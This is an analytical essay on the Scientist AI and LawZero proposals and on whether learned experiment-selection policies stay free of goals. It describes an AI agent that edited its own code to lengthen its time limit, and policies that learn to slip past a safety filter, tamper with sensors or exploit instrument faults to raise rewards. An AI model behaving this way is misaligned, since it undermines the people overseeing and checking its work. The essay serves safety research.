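A selection policy can optimize for the wrong target without any search inside its network, so finding no internal search wouldn't prove the policy harmless. What its training rewarded is easier to establish. The Scientist AI proposal takes this approach and aims to produce a powerful predictor with no goals by controlling what training can reward.

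In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI needs three properties to pose the dangers they describe: intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, which are the actions open to it. They call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. A chess program prefers winning to losing. A classifier trained only to give accurate probabilities has no such preference, but it would have one if training artificially gave one class twice the weight of another. The system they propose, the Scientist AI, should be intelligent but have no goals and few affordances. It has a world model that generates theories that could explain the data and gives each a probability, and an inference machine that uses these theories to answer questions with probabilities.

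### A learned generator of experiments

Critics doubt that such a system could do good science. The forum essay *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that actively seeking out information is usually the best way to do science, and that learning what causes what from observations alone requires causal assumptions.

In the 2025 plan, however, the Scientist AI would propose experiments, people would run or simulate them, and the results would be added to the data. There are too many possible experiments to list, so Bengio and colleagues want to train a network, the experiment generator, to propose them. This network would be a learned selection policy within a plan for a scientist without goals.

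They call an experiment informative if it is likely to reduce the uncertainty about which theory is right. A separate network would learn to estimate this information gain from simulated data, which a program would produce in three steps:

1. Sample an experiment from an exploratory version of the current generator.
2. Sample a relevant theory according to its posterior probability.
3. Sample a result that the experiment might give if that theory were true.

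The number that the network learns to predict is

log [ p(result | theory, experiment) / p(result | experiment) ]

Suppose two theories about a reaction are equally likely. The probability that added water will lower the yield is 90 percent under the first theory and 10 percent under the second, so the overall probability is 50 percent. If the program samples the first theory and the yield falls, the number is log(0.9/0.5) = 0.59. If the yield doesn't fall, it is log(0.1/0.5) = −1.61. The average, 0.9 × 0.59 − 0.1 × 1.61 = 0.37, is the information gain. It would be zero if both theories gave the same probability.

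The generator would be a GFlowNet, a network that learns to sample objects in proportion to a reward, so it would propose experiments with higher estimated gain more often. This optimizes less strongly than always picking the highest score. If one experiment has a gain of 0.37 and 1,000 others have a gain of 0.01 each, sampling in proportion to the gain proposes the best one only 3.6 percent of the time. Cubing the gains raises this to 98 percent. Bengio and colleagues mention that similar adjustments can turn a GFlowNet into an approximate optimizer, so people would decide how strongly the generator optimizes.

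Bengio and colleagues also warn that a system that designs real experiments might try to tamper with the sources of its information. Whether tampering would increase its reward depends on how the program measures information. Suppose a sensor always shows the value the first theory predicts, whatever happens in the flask. Under a model that accounts for the fault, the expected information from the sensor is zero. But a model that treats the reading as accurate becomes more certain, and a system rewarded for that certainty would gain reward from the fault. They suggest excluding tampering from the experiments the system may consider, and treating the AI's own computations as outside the world in which the experiments take place.

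### What consequence-invariant training rules out

LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded, published a more formal version of the proposal in July 2026. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) makes consequence-invariant training a central requirement. The predictor learns from a fixed dataset, and its training score measures only how far its answers are from the Bayesian posterior. Training may not reward or select a predictor for the observed or predicted effects of its deployed answers. Developers may compare saved versions on the fixed data, but may not keep one because its deployment turned out best.

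Lu and Bengio (2026) explain in *AI Safety* that the predictor can still forecast how an action would change the world, but causing that change doesn't improve its training score.

The requirement can also be stated mathematically. Suppose a token is equally likely, a priori, to land on the left or right, and published forecasts can nudge it either way. Swapping the labels "left" and "right" changes neither the past nor any prior probability, so training should treat a predictor and its mirror image alike. A penalty for inaccurate forecasts meets this condition, but a bonus for forecasts that push the token left does not.

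The safety argument then limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one whose answers would raise the risk of a specified harm beyond a set limit, even behind a safety filter:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with similar scores, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues expect C to be small because nothing in the training directly favors dangerous predictors. But nobody can compute C or R directly in practice, so we can use the formula to see what the predictor's safety depends on, but not to work out how safe it is.

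The guarantee covers only the predictor. The code around it, called the Scaffold, selects the queries and controls how the answers are used, and it can turn the whole system into an agent. Requirement 5.19 of the LawZero paper therefore says that every selection step outside the predictor must follow "explicit, audited criteria", such as the training score, calibration on the fixed data and the predictor's estimates of harm. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026), on a related design, also notes that the choice among several valid answers arises in the Scaffold, not the predictor.

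### Would the experiment generator meet that standard?

The generator's criterion is information gain, an explicit formula that people can audit. But a network would select the experiments, and its choices might follow the formula only approximately.

In an appendix, Bengio and colleagues discuss a similar component, a learned program that decides when to use tools such as databases. They write that it should be trained to improve the predictor's training score, not to achieve effects in the world. This standard doesn't apply straightforwardly to laboratory experiments, because the training score measures how far the predictor is from the posterior given the data already collected, and a new experiment adds data, which changes the posterior.

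One way to comply would be to let the network propose experiments and have ordinary code choose among them, as OptFormer does when it ranks its proposals by expected improvement (EI). The code would calculate each proposal's information gain from the predictor's probabilities, discard proposals with too high a risk of harm and recommend the most informative of the rest. An auditor could recompute every choice, but couldn't see why the network left other experiments out. Adding random experiments to the proposals would help show whether the network regularly misses better ones.

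The LawZero paper leaves the question open. It describes Requirement 5.19 as sufficient for its analysis, not as a full account of what makes a Scaffold acceptable, and lists safety arguments for agentic Scaffolds as future work. Bengio outlined one possible direction in an April 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin. A program could query the predictor for how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and use the answers to build a policy. Bayesian optimization with EI already does something similar on a small scale, without the safety goal. It uses the surrogate to predict each candidate's result and picks the candidate with the largest average gain.

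### The case against learned selection

A critic of learned selection could argue that a laboratory that replaces EI with MetaBO attaches an opaque, goal-like optimizer to a predictor that had no goals. On this view, people can see what a written rule maximizes, but training on results keeps whatever parameters led to good results, so it selects a policy for the effects of its choices. The policy, the critic would say, can learn strategies that span several experiments and that nobody wrote down, and nobody can read its aim from its parameters.

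Bengio's own account of AI agents supports the claim about training. In a September 2026 essay, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, he writes that trial-and-error training produces systems that act as if they were pursuing whatever earned them rewards, and that they keep doing so after training, when the rewards have stopped.

However, the critic overlooks that an EI program is already goal-directed by the 2025 definition, because it prefers high yields to low ones. It also fits the standard account of a rational agent that Bengio and colleagues start from, in which the agent has beliefs and preferences and picks the action with the highest expected utility. The surrogate supplies the beliefs, the improvement over the incumbent is the utility, and the program maximizes expected utility one step ahead.

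Bayesian optimization already has a goal, so MetaBO can't bring one back. But MetaBO can replace a goal that people can read with one they can't, and it can make the system look further ahead. Rules that maximize information gain come closer to having no goal, because they favor learning without favoring any particular theory.

### What the policy is able to do

An EI program has a goal but almost no ways to act on it. In *IQS-BO*, for example, the search space is a box in which every variable runs from 0 to 1, and the program can only choose points in that box. Learning the selection rule doesn't enlarge the box. In the dye laboratory, the worst possible policy could waste food coloring and the robot's time, but it couldn't order chemicals or edit the scores.

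In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues accept that narrow agents might be safe to operate if their abilities are limited enough. They give operating a drug-discovery robot as one example of a restricted range of actions, but they still suggest using the Scientist AI to check such an agent's actions for harm.

A box limits the kind of action, but an action inside it can still do harm. If the allowed temperatures and concentrations include a combination that explodes, EI could pick it as easily as a learned policy could. Someone therefore has to check the box itself, which is much harder when its points are drug molecules or DNA sequences than when they are mixtures of food coloring.

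Training usually takes place in a simulator, which limits what a policy can learn. Training rewarded MetaBO for finding high points on simulated functions. The simulations included no technicians to mislead or instruments to tamper with, so training couldn't have rewarded either behavior.

The 2025 paper doesn't treat simulation alone as a sufficient safeguard, though. It discusses whether the Scientist AI could end up like an agent trained by reinforcement learning in a simulated world, and lists three differences between the two. The Scientist AI considers many hypotheses instead of learning one policy that maximizes reward, it keeps no memory between questions, and it answers questions of every kind. MetaBO's network shares only the lack of memory. It is a reward-maximizing policy, and it is safe mainly because it can do so little.

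### A test for selection by consequences

The line between predicting and acting is less clear than the 2025 definition suggests. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one commenter imagines a network that classifies chess moves by quality. It becomes a chess player as soon as someone plays its top-ranked move, although nothing inside it has changed. The network in *IQS-BO* likewise selects experiments once ordinary code runs its top-ranked candidate.

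According to a reply in the discussion, agents still differ from pure predictors. An agent's outputs are worrying because training selects them to cause certain outcomes, so the right output depends on what people will do with it. A pure predictor's outputs should be the same however people respond to them.

We can test this by imagining a bug that makes the program pick the candidates with the lowest scores instead of the highest, both in training and in use. MetaBO would learn to give the best candidates the lowest scores, because those scores would now earn the most reward, and it would work as well as before. IQS-BO would learn the same probabilities as it would without the bug, because its training never runs the candidates it picks, so in use it would choose the candidates least likely to be best.

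Training on outcomes teaches the network to compensate for whatever lies between its output and the result. This is useful when the obstacle is a bug, but not when it is a safety check. Suppose training includes a filter that blocks experiments it predicts will overheat, and the best yields occur at settings where the filter underestimates the heat. Rewards for high yields would then teach the policy to propose settings that the filter wrongly allows. *IQS-BO* could also propose such a setting, but its training wouldn't have favored that setting for getting past the filter.

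The table applies the test to the main kinds of learned selector.

| Selector | Does training select it for what its choices bring about? | Where people can read the aim |
|---|---|---|
| MetaBO, FSAF, Deep Adaptive Design | Yes, over a whole run | The reward, though the policy may track something else |
| POLAR in its main tests | Yes, for one step | The reward, which also defines the ideal choice |
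| FunBO | Yes, over a whole run | The benchmark score and the finished code |
| OptFormer without re-ranking, BBO-Pile models | No, they imitate recorded choices | The name of the imitated optimizer |
| RIBBO, ZeroShotOpt | No, apart from a setting that ZeroShotOpt's developers chose by performance | The result that the user requests |
| *IQS-BO*, FIBO, *α-PFN* | No, they learn from labels | The label and the loss |
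| Scientist AI's experiment generator | Partly, through estimated information gain | The formula for information gain |

POLAR and *IQS-BO* are more similar than their places in the table suggest, because people can define and calculate POLAR's ideal choice as easily as the target in *IQS-BO*. Training that credits an early choice for later results is a larger change.

The generator is a borderline case. Its reward is a predicted effect of running the proposed experiment, and the LawZero paper forbids predicted effects as a training signal for the predictor. But the reward depends only on the experiment as written, so the generator's training wouldn't change to compensate if a laboratory ran a different experiment.

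A model can pick up goals through imitation even if its training doesn't reward them. Bengio and colleagues worry that a model trained to continue human text also picks up human drives, so they want the training data to record who said something separately from whether it is true. OptFormer's header similarly identifies the optimizer that chose a setting, so the network learns that this optimizer chose it, not that it was the right choice.

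### Strategies that nobody wrote

MetaBO's first experiments on some functions seem to serve mainly to identify the function. A perfect planner with a written goal would do the same, so this strategy is not by itself evidence of a hidden aim.

Suppose two experiments remain. One of four settings would improve the incumbent by 1 and the other three wouldn't improve it, but we don't know which is the good one. A diagnostic test at a fifth setting can't improve the incumbent but would reveal the good setting. EI is 0.25 for each of the four settings and zero for the diagnostic test, so an EI program tries two of the four and gains 0.5 on average. A planner that maximizes the expected final result runs the diagnostic test first, then tries the good setting and gains 1.

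The strategy of running the diagnostic test first can follow from a written goal without anyone writing down the strategy itself. But this strategy makes the policy harder to supervise. EI selects each experiment for its own expected gain, and a chemist can check that calculation. A policy that looks ahead can propose an experiment with no immediate value, and the chemist can't easily tell a useful diagnostic test from a pointless one. A program can calculate the best plan and compare it with the policy's choice only in small problems like this one.

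Nobody can read the policy's aim from its parameters. People can read the reward in the training code, but that shows what training selected for, not what the network learned. The parameters of *IQS-BO* are just as unreadable, so the opacity comes from using a neural network, whether or not it is trained on rewards. FunBO's search selects programs for their results but produces code that people can read.

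### Rewards from a real laboratory

The LawZero paper and the LessWrong discussion both treat feedback from the real world as a source of risk. According to the LessWrong reply, training is more likely to produce a dangerous agent when:

- the training signal depends more on outcomes
- those outcomes cover a longer period
- the feedback loop with the world is tighter
- more of the world lies between the model and the outcome

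A system trained on a company's share price over several years would rank high on all four. MetaBO's rewards depend on outcomes, but they cover only a few dozen experiments on a simulated function.

Laboratories have good reason to move further up this scale. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, argues that AI scientists need to learn from sparse, delayed and noisy feedback, including laboratory results. A laboratory can use these results as data to train a predictor of how reactions behave. The LawZero paper allows this if the results join a larger dataset for a later training run. The laboratory can also use them as rewards, which makes the system more likely to repeat the choices that preceded good results, whatever the reason for those results.

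The dye robot shows why the difference matters. Suppose its pipette carries a little dye from one well into the next, and a dark mixture raises the scores of the wells that follow. The surrogate predicts each score from the mixture alone, so an EI program treats the carryover as noise. A policy trained on the robot's scores over whole runs could learn to make a dark mixture early because that raises later scores. The best recipe it found would fail with a clean pipette. Nobody would have intended this strategy, and a policy could not learn it in a simulator without carryover.

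Learning the trick would take a lot of data. A run on the dye robot lasts about four hours, so 1,000 runs would take more than five months of continuous operation. The risk is therefore greater for fast, automated laboratories and for policies that already work well and need only a little more training.

Developers can also introduce selection by consequences without rewards. If they retrain a predictor every month and keep whichever version led to the best yields, they are selecting it for its effects on the laboratory. Choosing one of eight versions provides at most three bits of selection, far less than adjusting millions of parameters with rewards, but the effect can build up over many rounds.

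### Choosing when to stop and what to measure

On any one function, MetaBO's reward (the negative simple regret) and the neural acquisition process's reward (the incumbent's value) differ only by a constant, so the same choices maximize both when the number of experiments is fixed. If the policy can also end the run, the two rewards can lead to opposite behavior.

Suppose the optimum is 1.0, the incumbent is 0.8 and up to five experiments remain. If none of them improves on the incumbent, running all five gives a total of −1.0 under MetaBO's reward and +4.0 under the other. MetaBO's reward is never above zero, so a policy that could stop would maximize its total by stopping at once. Under the other reward, it would maximize its total by using every experiment, even after finding the optimum. The laboratory would want neither behavior. A written rule, such as stopping when the expected gain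 is worth less than the cost of another experiment, would be easier to check.

Control over software widens the range of actions much further. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes The AI Scientist, a research agent that could edit its own experiment code and raised its time limit from two hours to four after running out of time. A policy that can only choose points in a bounded search space couldn't have done this, though the example doesn't show that rewards for experimental results cause such behavior.

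Letting the policy choose the instrument creates a similar problem. If one of two instruments reads five points too high, a policy rewarded for high readings will learn to use it. EI would also favor that instrument if applied to the raw readings, but a chemist could see why in the surrogate's predictions and correct for it. With a learned policy, the preference could stay hidden in the parameters and carry over to the next project. A laboratory can reduce this risk by using written code to choose the instrument and by testing the final recipe on an instrument that wasn't used to train the policy.
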